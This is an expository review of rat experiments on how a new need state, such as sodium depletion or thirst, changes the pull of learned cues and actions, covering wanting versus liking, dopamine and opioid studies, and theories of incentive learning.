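Hungry male rats learned about two compartments with different wall patterns. One contained a 3% salt solution and the other a 3% sugar solution, each with its own flavor, orange or grape. The rats spent 20 minutes in one compartment or the other on each of eight training days, then had a baseline test in which they could move freely between the two. After four more days of training, the experimenters injected them with furosemide and put them on a sodium-free diet. Two days later, the rats could again move between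 the compartments, which now contained the flavored water without salt or sugar.

A control group of 19 rats spent more time in the salt compartment than they had in the baseline test, and less in the sugar compartment, even though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium. The rats were also hungry and had drunk more of the sugar solution during training, so a general increase in their desire for rewards should have drawn them to the sugar compartment at least as much.

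The design also addresses a possible objection to the lever experiment. Some rats preferred one compartment from the start, whatever they had drunk there, so Chang and Smith measured how much each rat's time in a compartment changed between the two tests, rather than just which one it preferred. They report that their control rats consistently increased their time in the salt compartment.

But the experiment is an easier test than the original in one important respect, because none of the rats had to overcome a learned urge to flee from the salt compartment. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning*, a summary of the 2017 experiment, describes the salt as "less desirable" than the sugar, which is much milder than disgusting. The solution was a third as strong as the one in the lever experiment, and the rats could choose whether to drink it.

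The test also can't show as precisely when the change happened, because the experimenters measured where the rats spent their time over 20 minutes, not how they first responded to a cue. The flavored water was still there, so a rat could have tasted the flavor that had accompanied the salt and stayed because of that. The experiment supports the broader finding that rats seek salt cues in a new need state, and extends it to males and to a different kind of cue, but it does not repeat the sudden change from strong avoidance to attraction.

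Other work confirms that the taste itself changes value. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) squirted salt solutions into rats' mouths. The squirts prompted appetitive behavior only in rats that lacked sodium, and this behavior faded when the solution was strong enough to make up the shortage during the session. The experiment measured responses to the salt, not to a cue that predicted it, so it supports only the second half of the day 13 test.

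A result from Mitchell Roitman's laboratory is harder to reconcile with the lever experiment. In *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning, while rats received squirts of strong salt water. Rats that lacked sodium released a burst of dopamine when they tasted the salt, even if they had never experienced it before. But *Parallels and Overlap*, a later review from the same laboratory, reports that rats trained only with normal sodium levels showed no dopamine response to a cue for the salt when they later lacked sodium. Rats trained while they lacked sodium did respond to the cue, but only if they also lacked sodium during the test.

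The finding concerns dopamine release at one site in the brain, not whether the rats approached the cue, so it is not a failed replication of the behavior in the lever experiment. If dopamine release directly measured a cue's value, these rats would have failed the test that the rats in the lever experiment passed. The finding does pose a problem for the explanation Robinson and Berridge favor, in which the lever became attractive because the new need state changed how the brain's dopamine-related circuits responded to it.

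## Wanting and liking: what changes in the brain

Robinson and Berridge explain the rats' sudden attraction to the salt lever by separating two reactions to a reward that usually occur together. Wanting is the pull of a cue or outcome on behavior, and liking is the pleasure reaction to the outcome. If the brain produces them separately, a new need state could make a rat want a salt cue before it has found out that it now likes salt.

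### Telling wanting from liking

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, add learning as a third component of reward. Learning includes simple associations, such as between a lever and a taste, and more deliberate expectations.

Experimenters measure liking by the licking and gaping described earlier. They measure wanting by how readily an animal approaches a cue, how hard it works for an outcome or how often it returns to a drink. An animal's learned predictions are harder to observe, so experimenters usually control them through training. If a cue has always come before food in training, it predicts food equally well for every trained animal.

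*Neural activity in the ventral pallidum* (2016) describes an experiment that used this approach. The ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and passes them on to other brain regions. A cue predicted a reward equally well for sign-trackers, the rats that approach the cue itself, and for goal-trackers. In sign-trackers, more pallidal neurons responded to the cue, and their activity changed more. Across the rats, neural activity increased with attraction to the cue, so it reflected more than the prediction of a reward.

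Neither wanting nor liking has to be a conscious feeling. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts the words in quotation marks when they refer to processes that researchers can detect from outside, whether or not anyone feels them. In one experiment he reviews, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces and less after the angry ones. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects that science cannot determine whether animals feel anything, and he treats conscious feeling as the essence of emotion. That dispute matters little for the salt experiments, because they concern what a rat does when a cue appears.

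Zhang and colleagues distinguish wanting from prediction by dividing value into four kinds. Remembered utility is how good an outcome was in the past, predicted utility is how good the individual expects it to be, and experienced utility is how good it is when it arrives. Zhang and colleagues equate wanting with the fourth kind, decision utility, which is how strongly the outcome attracts the individual now. The four normally match, but the researchers argue that a change in bodily state or a drug can alter decision utility alone.

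In *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, McClure, Daw and Montague had proposed a simpler account that equated wanting with cached value. If they were right, a cue's power to motivate the animal could change only after the animal had experienced the outcome again, so a brain recording during an extinction test could test their account.

### Pallidal neurons and the salt tone

In a 2009 study at the University of Michigan, Amy Tindell and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats. By Zhang and colleagues' account, rats with normal sodium levels learned that one tone came before a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater, and another before a squirt of sugar solution. A third sound predicted nothing. During training, the neurons fired strongly to the sugar tone but not to the salt tone.

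Overnight, the experimenters then induced a sodium appetite in the rats for the first time, using the same two drugs as in the later lever experiment. The next day they played each tone several times without any squirts. The salt tone now produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. Firing to the sugar tone did not increase, and the sound that predicted nothing still had little effect, so the drugs had not simply made the neurons more excitable.

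A cached value could not have changed this way, because the rats had not tasted salt since the drugs took effect. The brain must have combined the memory of which tone went with salt with the new need for it before the signal reached the ventral pallidum.

It is less clear that the firing represented wanting. Three years earlier, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Ventral Pallidum Firing Codes Hedonic Reward*, had recorded from the same structure while rats tasted salt. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, a review of research on food reward, the neurons normally fired vigorously to sugar but not to very salty water. Once the rats had a salt appetite, they fired to salt much as they normally did to sugar. The ventral pallidum also contains a small area where opioid drugs increase liking reactions, and shutting that area down makes rats react with disgust even to sweet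 tastes. Firing to the salt tone could therefore reflect wanting triggered by the tone, anticipation of a pleasant taste, or both.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, because neurons cannot fire less than zero times a second, their silence during the salt tone could mean that the tone was repellent or merely unattractive. The recordings show that the tone gained value, but they cannot show by themselves that its value went from negative to positive. The lever experiment later provided that evidence, when the rats switched from avoidance to approach.

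### Amphetamine and the cue nearest the sugar

In an experiment published in 2005, Tindell and colleagues tried to separate wanting, liking and prediction in time. Rats learned a fixed sequence of one cue, a second cue and then sugar. The first cue was the earliest sign that sugar was coming, the second came when sugar was close, and the sugar itself brought the pleasure.

The three explanations of pallidal firing predict different orders. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies value by 0.8:

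| What the firing might track | First cue | Second cue | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Prediction error after training | Highest | Near zero | Near zero |
| Wanting | Lower | Highest | Lower |

If the neurons tracked cached value, they should fire most to the sugar and least to the first cue. If they tracked prediction error, they should fire most to the first cue, because it is the only event a trained rat can't predict. If they tracked wanting, they should fire most to the second cue, because wanting should peak when the reward is close but has not yet arrived. Consistent with this, the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue than during the first.

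After training, the experimenters gave some rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and then waited a month. This treatment can cause sensitization, a lasting increase in how strongly the brain's dopamine-related circuits respond. They then recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum on days with and without a fresh dose of amphetamine. Sensitization and the fresh dose each raised firing more to the second cue than to the first cue or the sugar, and their effects added together.

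The rats still received sugar in this test, unlike in an extinction test, so they could have learned new values for the cues. If the drugs had made the sugar seem better, the temporal-difference rule would have raised the value of the second cue, which came just before the sugar, before raising the value of the first. But this explanation requires a stronger response to the sugar, and the recordings did not show one. In other experiments, amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens made rats respond more to sugar cues without increasing their liking reactions to sugar.

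The drug results are better evidence than the salt results that wanting can rise on its own. They are also the basis of a theory of addiction in which sensitized circuits make drug cues more compelling, even to people who no longer enjoy the drug much or expect to. But the drugs amplified an attraction the rats already had, whereas a salt appetite turned avoidance into attraction. A model that only multiplies a cue's learned value can explain the first change but not the second, so Zhang and colleagues needed two versions of their formula.

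### Fos in rats that met the salt lever

Because recordings from one structure cannot show activity elsewhere in the brain, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after a period of strong activity, in 21 rats that were not in the behavioral study. Some rats encountered the salt lever, without any salt, during their first sodium appetite. Others had the appetite but encountered neither lever nor salt, and still others had the appetite and tasted a 3% salt solution. A control group had normal sodium levels.

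The paper gives these increases over the control group, with p-values in brackets. A dash means its text reports no figure for that comparison.

| Brain region | Appetite and salt lever | Appetite alone | Appetite and salt taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front half of medial shell | 1,700% (0.004) | – | >550% (0.043) |
| Nucleus accumbens, rear half of medial shell | About threefold (0.039) | – | >325% (0.039) |
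| Nucleus accumbens, core | "Intense" (0.035) | >500% (0.025) | >525% (0.025) |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | >600% (0.006) | – | >262% (0.058) |
| Ventral tegmental area | >450% (0.033) | – | – |
| Infralimbic cortex | >550% (0.021) | >250% (0.010) | >195% (0.089) |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | >333% (0.111) | – | – |

The ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, contains dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens. The last two regions are parts of the prefrontal cortex. Robinson and Berridge's abstract lists the orbitofrontal cortex among the regions with elevated Fos, but the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). If there were no real effect, an increase at least this large would still occur about one time in nine.

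The other results also warrant some caution. Splitting 21 rats into four groups leaves only about five animals in each, and testing more regions makes a chance difference more likely. If we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the seven regions in the table, only the front half of the accumbens shell and the front half of the ventral pallidum remain significant for the rats that met the lever. The sizes of the increases are also uncertain, because the 1,700% in the results section would be an eighteenfold increase, but the discussion section describes increases of "up to 10-fold".

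Still, the pattern fits the behavior. Salt appetite alone raised Fos in fewer regions and by smaller amounts, so the lever seems to have added to the activity. The paper does not describe a group that saw the salt lever when their sodium levels were normal, or one that saw the sugar lever during the salt appetite, so it is hard to know how much of the activity depended on the match between a salt cue and a need for salt.

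The Fos data do not separate wanting from liking either. The largest increase was in the front half of the accumbens shell, which contains another area where drugs can intensify the pleasure of a taste. This increase might reflect the liking reactions that most rats in the behavioral study made to the lever.

### Rats without a neocortex

Fos shows that a region was active, but researchers can remove tissue to test more directly whether the rat needed that region. In 1982, Wirsig and Grill reported that rats still showed the basic lever-pressing effect for salt after losing most of their neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that includes the prefrontal regions in the table. This suggests that structures below the neocortex can link a learned cue for salt to a new need for it.

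Dickinson's experiments suggested that cues in the chamber are enough to produce the extra pressing. If so, the rat doesn't have to work out which action will bring salt. It also doesn't have to overcome disgust, since it drank the salt willingly during training. The result therefore doesn't show whether intact rats use the neocortex too, or whether a rat without one would run to a lever it had learned to avoid.

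### Dopamine and the need for sodium

Robinson and Berridge attribute the lever's new appeal to dopamine-related circuits, and a sodium shortage does seem to affect them. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control of Sodium Appetite*, a review, reports that sodium depletion reduces the activity of the dopamine transporter in the nucleus accumbens. The transporter clears released dopamine, so dopamine should linger when the transporter is less active. Angiotensin II also increases Fos in the accumbens and the ventral tegmental area. Deoxycorticosterone, the other hormone involved in the drug treatment, does not, but it seems to increase dopamine production.

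In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied dopamine neurons. They compared Fos in rats with and without a sodium shortage and found no difference in the ventral tegmental area (p = 0.88). They then measured the activity of dopamine neurons in six rats as the animals drank. A five-second tone came before every drink, which was sugar solution three times out of four and salt solution otherwise.

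When the rats had enough sodium, dopamine activity rose as they drank sugar and fell below its usual level when salt arrived. When they lacked sodium, activity peaked sharply at the taste of salt, higher than for sugar, and the response to sugar shrank somewhat. So the shortage changed how the neurons responded to tastes rather than raising their activity in general. The rats also licked a little more during the tone when they lacked sodium, but because the same tone came before both drinks, the experiment could not show whether a cue for salt in particular had gained value.

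The same researchers then asked whether rats need this system to drink salt solution. They temporarily shut down the nucleus accumbens in seven rats and counted licks for an hour. Rats short of sodium began fewer bouts of licking at the salt solution, but each bout was about as long as before. Researchers often use the number of bouts to measure motivation and their length to measure how much an animal enjoys the drink, so Verharen and colleagues concluded that the accumbens contributes to wanting salt but not to liking it. Even so, the rats licked the salt solution an average of 323 times, compared with about four times for water. Shutting down part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference.

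When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens, the rats drank as much salt as usual. Earlier researchers had likewise found that rats kept their salt appetite after losing either the ventral tegmental area or dopamine terminals throughout the brain. Verharen and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons detect the change in salt's value, but that the change must come from elsewhere.

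These findings weaken the claim that salt appetite as a whole depends on dopamine. They count less against the claim that dopamine makes salt cues attractive, because the rats had salt right in front of them and did not have to respond to a distant signal. The stronger challenge comes from Roitman's laboratory, where a salt cue produced no burst of dopamine in the accumbens if rats had learned about it when their sodium levels were normal. The pallidal neurons that Tindell recorded did respond to such a cue. Both findings could be right if information about salt reaches the ventral pallidum by a route that does not need a dopamine burst in the part of the accumbens that Roitman's laboratory measured. To test the dopamine explanation directly, an experimenter could block dopamine just before the salt lever first appears in the new state and see whether the rats still approach it.

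### Does salt show wanting without liking?

The full title of Tindell's 2009 paper describes its subject as "wanting" what was never "liked". This is true of the rats' past, because they had always found such strong salt disgusting. But liking for salt rises in the same need state, so the title does not mean that the rats wanted something they would not like now. In the lever experiment, most rats began making liking reactions to the lever before they tasted any salt.

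The salt experiments therefore separate wanting from remembered value but not from present liking. The rats may have approached the lever because it had become attractive in itself, as Robinson and Berridge believe, or because the thought of salt had first become pleasant and that pleasure drew them to the lever. The timing slightly favors the first explanation, because the rats approached within seconds of the lever's appearance, while their liking reactions came mostly near the end of the eight seconds it was present. But a rat running toward a lever may not show that it anticipates a taste until the squirt is due.

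In *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge (2023) argues that desire is psychologically distinct from predicted gain and depends on different brain mechanisms. The two usually match so closely that some researchers define desire as nothing more than a prediction of gain, but Berridge argues that individuals can desire even outcomes they remember and predict to be bad.

It is easier to defend the claim that the salt rats wanted something they remembered as bad than the claim that they wanted something they predicted would be bad. If a prediction is what a rat would expect from past squirts, the second claim is also true. But the rats' liking reactions to the lever suggest that some part of the brain already anticipated a good taste. If that anticipation counts as a prediction, the rats wanted something they predicted would be good. The sugar experiment with amphetamine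 avoids this disagreement, which is partly about what to call a prediction, because wanting rose without a matching rise in the response to the sugar.

Peter Dayan, Berridge's coauthor on the 2014 paper about Pavlovian learning, has proposed a closer connection between wanting and liking. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) finds it surprising that the two can diverge, as they reportedly do in addiction. The benefit of food arrives long after the meal, when it is hard to tell which of many actions produced it. Dayan suggests that liking is an immediate guess at that benefit, based on taste and smell, which lets the animal start learning straight away. If the food later proves more or less nourishing than it tasted, its nutritional value should override the guess.

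Dayan uses a reinforcement learning method called potential-based shaping, which gives a learner an early bonus and takes it back later. For example, suppose a bite of food tastes like it is worth 5 but turns out to be worth 2. The animal receives 5 at once, and digestion later brings a correction of −3, so the total is still 2. The early guess speeds up learning without changing which food is best.

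Salt fits this account well. A body short of sodium benefits more from salt, so a good estimate of salt's long-run value should rise, and liking rises with it. Rats also stop drinking soon after tasting enough salt, before the sodium has had its full effect on the body, which would make sense on this account. On this view, the new wanting and the new liking could both be estimates of the same long-run benefit, and the rats' behavior gives no reason to treat them as independent.

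The two views differ most over cases in which wanting exceeds any sensible estimate of benefit, as in addiction. Dayan accepts that dopamine may not control liking reactions directly, but he thinks liking has to act through dopamine systems to guide choice properly. The salt experiments can't distinguish between the views because the body's need for salt raises its benefit, the pleasure of its taste and the pull of its cues together. An experiment that could distinguish between them would have to separate these effects, for instance by depriving rats of sodium while preventing salt from tasting good, and then testing whether the lever still attracted them.

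## Incentive learning: when rats must first taste the outcome in the new state

The salt experiments mostly tested how rats respond to cues. When rats instead have to perform an action to get an outcome, and their need for it changes, they often keep acting as though its value had not changed. The best evidence comes from a long series of experiments on hunger and thirst that Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues began at the University of Cambridge in the 1980s.

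### An old puzzle about thirsty rats

Psychologists had encountered the problem decades earlier. In one common kind of experiment, thirsty rats learned the way to water and also came across food, which they didn't need then. The experimenter then made them hungry. In 1952, Donald Thistlethwaite reported that rats that had learned while thirsty kept seeking water when they were hungry.

Edward Tolman, who argued that rats learn facts about their surroundings as well as habits, had already offered a possible explanation for this in 1949. As Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) describe in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, he proposed that an animal learns what something is worth in a need state by consuming it in that state. Clark Hull's rival theory implied that a change in need should alter behavior at once, because Hull held that the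 strength of a learned response depends directly on how deprived the animal is.

If a rat trained while thirsty kept going to the water when hungry, experiments like Thistlethwaite's could not show why. The rat might have known where the food was without knowing that the food was now valuable, as Tolman would have said. But thirsty rats may ignore food, so it might never have learned where the food was. A better test would make rats work for both food and water during training.

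### Sugar water or pellets

Dickinson and G. R. Dawson ran such a test in the late 1980s. They trained hungry rats on two actions that earned different rewards, for example pressing a lever for sugar water and pulling a chain for food pellets. A hungry rat can use both rewards, so the rats learned both actions. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them an extinction test.

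Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, so a thirsty rat that planned with the right values should have favored the action that earned sugar water. The rats showed this preference only if they had earlier been allowed to consume both rewards while thirsty.

A further experiment, which Byrnes describes, suggests that extra experience with the rewards helps only if the rats are thirsty at the time. Before the rats had seen the lever or the chain, they received pellets and sugar water from time to time. Some rats were hungry during these sessions and others were thirsty. All of them then learned the two actions while hungry and took the test while thirsty. Only the rats that had been thirsty in the early sessions favored the sugar-water action.

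A cached value can't explain how these rats succeeded. When they drank sugar water while thirsty, they had never pressed the lever, so they had no value for pressing that the experience could have changed. They must have combined two memories, one of what the lever produced and another of what sugar water was like when they were thirsty. The rats that failed had learned just as much about the lever, but they seem not to have learned the value of the drink when thirsty.

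The rule does not hold for every change of need. In another experiment, thirsty rats earned sugar water with one action and a salt solution with another. When they were later hungry, they favored the sugar-water action in extinction, even though rats had failed to adjust to the opposite shift, from hunger to thirst. One possible reason is that thirsty rats eat less dry food, so they may have been somewhat hungry during training and already learned that sugar water is good in that state.

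### Becoming full or no longer thirsty

Balleine (1992) tested a simpler change, from hungry to full. Rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry. Half had eaten the pellets earlier, when they were not short of food. After training, some rats from each group had unlimited food in their home cages and the others stayed hungry. Then all the rats had an extinction test.

Only the full rats that had previously eaten the pellets when full pressed less than the hungry rats. The other full rats pressed about as much as the hungry ones, whereas Hull's theory predicted that all the full rats would press less. Balleine found the same pattern when the reward was a solution of maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate.

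The effect also works in the other direction. Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, report that rats trained when they weren't hungry did not press the lever more when they became hungry, unless they had eaten that food while hungry. The rats had surely been hungry before, but the food was new to them, and they could not judge from past hunger alone how much it would be worth to them.

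Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between restricted and free access to water. Half of them tasted the reward, a flavored sugar or maltodextrin solution, only on thirsty days, and the other half only on free-access days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. For the test, half of each group had free access to water again.

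| When the rats first tasted the solution | State at the test | Presses in last training session | Presses in extinction test, as share of last session | Presses once the lever worked again, as share of last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With plenty of water | Plenty of water | 314 | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Plenty of water | 271 | 107% | 77% |
| With plenty of water | Thirsty | 293 | 66% | 96% |
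| Thirsty | Thirsty | 301 | 53% | 85% |

In the extinction test, the rats in the top row pressed reliably less than the other three groups. They had tasted the solution when they were not thirsty, and they were not thirsty during the test. Rats with the same early experience pressed more when they took the test thirsty, so the early tasting alone had not put the top-row rats off the solution.

The last column comes from a session in which the lever delivered the solution again. Both groups with plenty of water now pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups, so the solution was worth less to rats that were not thirsty, whatever their history. The rats in the second row were the only ones that pressed less in this session than in the extinction test, as we would expect if they found out only then how little they wanted the drink.

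The figure of 107% is odd. If these rats had just failed to notice the change, they should have pressed about as much as the thirsty rats, but they pressed twice as much. Each group had only eight rats, and Lopez and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

### Could the chamber explain it?

Dickinson had found that rats with a new salt appetite pressed more because of cues in the chamber, not because pressing had produced salt. Chamber cues could also affect pressing here. If a rat associates the chamber with a drink it finds dull when it isn't thirsty, being in the chamber may make it do less of everything there.

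Lopez and colleagues designed their second experiment to test this. They first gave 36 rats both solutions, one on days when the rats were thirsty and the other on days when they had plenty of water. The rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Since both solutions came in the same chamber, its cues should have affected both actions equally.

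When the rats were not thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had already drunk in that state. They must have known which action produced which drink. This is much better evidence of planning than the sodium experiments provide, but the rats took account of their new need only when planning for an outcome they had already tried in that state.

### The lever and the food flap

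In Balleine's 1992 experiment, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Balleine had meant to study lever pressing, but he also found, unexpectedly, that the rats' use of the flap gave a different result.

Some rats had learned to press the lever while hungry and had never eaten the pellets when full. When tested full, they pressed often but did not go through the flap to look for food. Rats that had learned when not hungry and were tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. So in the same session, a rat's pressing matched how hungry it had been during training, while its use of the flap matched how hungry it was during the test.

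A full rat that hasn't yet eaten a pellet in that state keeps pressing the lever but opens the flap less. Some part of its brain must have registered the drop in the pellets' value without the rat retasting them. This is a problem for the simplest version of Tolman's idea, which predicts that the rat will keep doing both until it eats one.

Byrnes points out that the flap may have smelled of food. The smell might attract a hungry rat but not a full one, without either having to predict anything. The flap was also a good Pavlovian cue, because food had always been just behind it. If rats approach the flap for the same reason they approach a lever that signals food, it would make sense for their approach to change at once, as it did with the salt lever. Daw and colleagues mention a related result from a task with a Pavlovian cue and no lever, in which even extensively trained rats went to the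 food dish less after the food lost value.

Another possibility is that the effect of retasting depends on how close an action is to the food. In 1995, Balleine and three colleagues studied rats that had to perform a chain of actions. By Byrnes's account, retasting made only a slight difference to actions with an almost immediate result and a bigger difference to actions further from the food.

In the later experiment by Balleine and colleagues, rats became ill after earning sugar. The result fits this pattern because only the action nearest the sugar changed before the rats tasted it again. Half the rats performed the two actions in the opposite order, so the smell or shape of the equipment can't explain the difference.

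If distance from the outcome matters, the type of learning may explain less of the difference between the salt and sugar-water experiments than it seems to. The salty squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over and open the flap. But distance can't explain everything, because rats in the sugar-water experiment did favor the right action once they had drunk sugar water while thirsty, even though the lever was no closer to the drink than before.

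### Dickinson and Balleine's theory

Dickinson and Balleine retell a personal story that Dickinson uses to illustrate the theory. On holiday in Sicily, a thirsty Dickinson tried watermelon for the first time at a market in Palermo and thought it delicious. That evening Dickinson drank too much red wine and was violently sick. A couple of days later, thirsty again, Dickinson went back for more watermelon. The sight of it caused a brief wave of nausea, which Dickinson ignored, but the first bite was disgusting, and Dickinson has never knowingly eaten watermelon since.

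The sickness had produced an aversion to the watermelon rather than the wine because only the watermelon's flavor was new. The puzzle is that Dickinson still wanted watermelon when setting out for the square. The aversion already existed, but it didn't affect the plan until Dickinson tasted the fruit again.

Balleine and Dickinson tried the same thing with rats in 1991. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, and then received an injection that made them mildly ill. In a later extinction test, they pressed as much as ever. Once they could earn sugar water again and had tasted it, they stopped. Other rats tasted sugar water in a separate cage after the illness and before the test. These rats pressed little from the start, even though pressing the lever had never given them anything unpleasant.

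To explain this, Dickinson and Balleine divide the mind into two systems. One consists of reflexes and habits, and bodily needs act on it directly. For instance, the first time a rat short of sodium tastes strong salt, it licks instead of gaping, without any learning. The other plans, using beliefs about what actions produce and stored values for those outcomes. Hunger, thirst and illness cannot change these values directly.

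In their account, conscious feeling connects the two. When a rat drinks sugar water after the illness, the reflex system reacts with disgust and the rat feels it. The planning system then gives a low value to whatever the rat was perceiving when it had the feeling, in this case the sugar water. From then on, the rat can use that value without feeling anything.

Researchers tested parts of this account with drugs such as ondansetron, which reduces nausea and rats' disgust reactions to a taste that has made them ill. Balleine and colleagues reported in 1995 that rats that had retasted the sugar water under ondansetron were later more willing to press for it. The drug seems to have prevented them from learning how bad the sugar water had become.

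The same drug had no effect when the rats received it just before the lever test. According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's rival theory, the somatic marker hypothesis, thinking about a goal brings back some of the bodily feeling that went with it. If the rats had avoided the lever because the thought of sugar water made them queasy, the drug should have made them press more. They seem instead to have relied on a stored value that no longer depended on nausea.

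A similar experiment raised an outcome's value. Rats that were not hungry learned to press for a tasty food, then ate some of it elsewhere. Some ate it after an injection of midazolam, a sedative that increases liking reactions. These rats later pressed more in extinction than rats that had not eaten the food under the drug.

The experiments support the claim that a rat's reaction while it retastes an outcome sets the value it later uses. They do not show that the rat has to be conscious of the reaction. Dickinson and Balleine acknowledge that a mechanism without consciousness could have evolved, just as a factory sensor can send a tank's pressure reading to a computer without anything feeling the pressure. An unconscious signal from the reflex system would produce the same results with ondansetron and midazolam.

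It is also uncertain how strict the rule is. Robert Rescorla reported in the early 1990s that illness could make rats perform an action less even if they hadn't retasted the outcome. In the chain experiment described above, illness likewise had an immediate effect on the action nearest the sugar. Yet lever pressing did not change in the 1991 experiment, where the lever was about as close to the sugar. Small differences in training or in how ill the rats became may explain the conflicting results, but a theory in which the planning system can learn values only through felt experience doesn't predict which differences will matter.

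The theory also has trouble explaining the salt lever result. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that Berridge's wanting belongs to the system of reflexes and habits. But they describe habits as storing no information about the outcome, and rats could not have picked out the salt lever without some memory that it went with salt. Dayan and Berridge avoid this problem by proposing that Pavlovian learning has its own model of what follows what. They suggest that planning for actions may still depend on remembered pleasure, which would explain why rats need to retaste the outcome only for actions.

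### What if the rat already knows?

Daw and colleagues interpret these experiments differently. They suggest that the planning system may already have the right value for the outcome in the new state, but that this estimate is too uncertain to override the cached value. Retasting the outcome would then confirm the estimate and let the planning system take control.

In their model, planning and caching each produce an estimate of an action's value, Q, along with a variance, σ², that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The brain uses whichever estimate is more certain:

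Q = Q(planning) if σ²(planning) < σ²(caching), and otherwise Q = Q(caching)

The animal then chooses an action at random, favoring those with higher values. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to e^(βQ(a)), so a larger β makes the animal more likely to pick the action with the highest value.

Suppose a rat learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for pellets, and both actions have a cached value of 0.8. The rat is now thirsty, and its planning system correctly estimates that the lever is still worth 0.8 but the chain only 0.2. If the variance is 0.03 for planning and 0.02 for caching, the cached values determine the rat's choice, and it is equally likely to press or pull. Now suppose that drinking sugar water and eating pellets while thirsty lowers the variance for planning to 0.01 without changing the planning system's estimates. Those estimates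 now determine the choice, and with β set to 3, the rat is about six times as likely to press as to pull (e^1.8 ≈ 6).

This would explain why rats that fail the test with the lever can still pass it with the flap. In the model, each further step of planning adds some error, so planning is more reliable for actions close to the food. The model also fits Dickinson and colleagues' finding that the effect of retasting depended on how much the rats had trained. A long-practiced action has a more certain cached value, which would be harder for the planning system to override.

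There is separate evidence that habits can hide knowledge a rat still has. Dickinson and Balleine describe a 2003 experiment by Coutureau and Killcross, who trained rats for so long that they kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value. When the experimenters temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, the rats' pressing again depended on the food's current value, so they had evidently not forgotten what the lever produced.

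But the model fits the original sugar-water experiment less well. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, planning stays in control even after long training when there are two actions with two different rewards, because the rat has less experience of each and cached values need more experience than planned ones to become reliable. Dickinson and Dawson's experiment and Lopez and colleagues' second experiment both used two actions and two rewards. For caching to take control in these cases, a change of need state would have to make the planning system's value estimates much less certain. That is plausible, but Daw and colleagues discuss incentive learning only briefly and did not simulate it.

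Their account also leaves open how the planning system could correctly estimate the value of sugar water to a thirsty rat that has never drunk it while thirsty. The system might generalize from plain water or use an inborn evaluator. Without such a source, it would have no correct estimate for retasting to confirm.

The two accounts predict different results if an experimenter disables caching. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, keeps rats sensitive to an outcome's value even after long training. Suppose rats with this damage learn to press for pellets while hungry and then take an extinction test while full, without having eaten the pellets in that state. If Daw and colleagues are right, the rats should immediately press less, because nothing competes with their planning system. If Dickinson and Balleine are right, the rats should keep pressing, because their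 planning system still has only the old value. The drug experiments cannot decide between the accounts, because under either account a rat could learn from an unusually pleasant or unpleasant retasting.

### Blocking dopamine and opioids

In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues tested whether rats need dopamine to learn an outcome's new value, using flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. They first confirmed that the drug affects responses to cues. A cue for a reward normally makes a rat go to where the reward arrives and work harder at an action it has already learned, but under flupenthixol the cue had neither effect.

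They then gave rats flupenthixol and let them taste a sugar reward while much hungrier than they had been in training. The drug did not stop the sugar from becoming more palatable to the hungry rats. In a later test without the drug, those that had retasted the sugar under flupenthixol still worked harder for it, so they had learned its new value while their dopamine receptors were blocked.

This result supports a distinction between the pull of a cue and the value of an action's outcome. It may also help explain why a cue's effect can change immediately when an action's does not, though the experiment did not test the cue in an untried need state. Blocking receptors throughout the body is fairly crude, but the same dose of the drug abolished the cue's effect, so the dose was not too low to work.

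Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, seem to be more important for retasting. In a 2009 experiment, Kate Wassum, Sean Ostlund, Nigel Maidment and Balleine used naloxone to block opioid receptors in different parts of the rat brain. Rats normally find sugar more palatable when they are hungrier, and after tasting it in that state they work harder for it. Naloxone in the nucleus accumbens shell or the ventral pallidum prevented the increase in palatability, but the rats still worked harder later. When naloxone was given in the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps link events with their value, the sugar became more palatable as usual, but the rats did not work harder for it.

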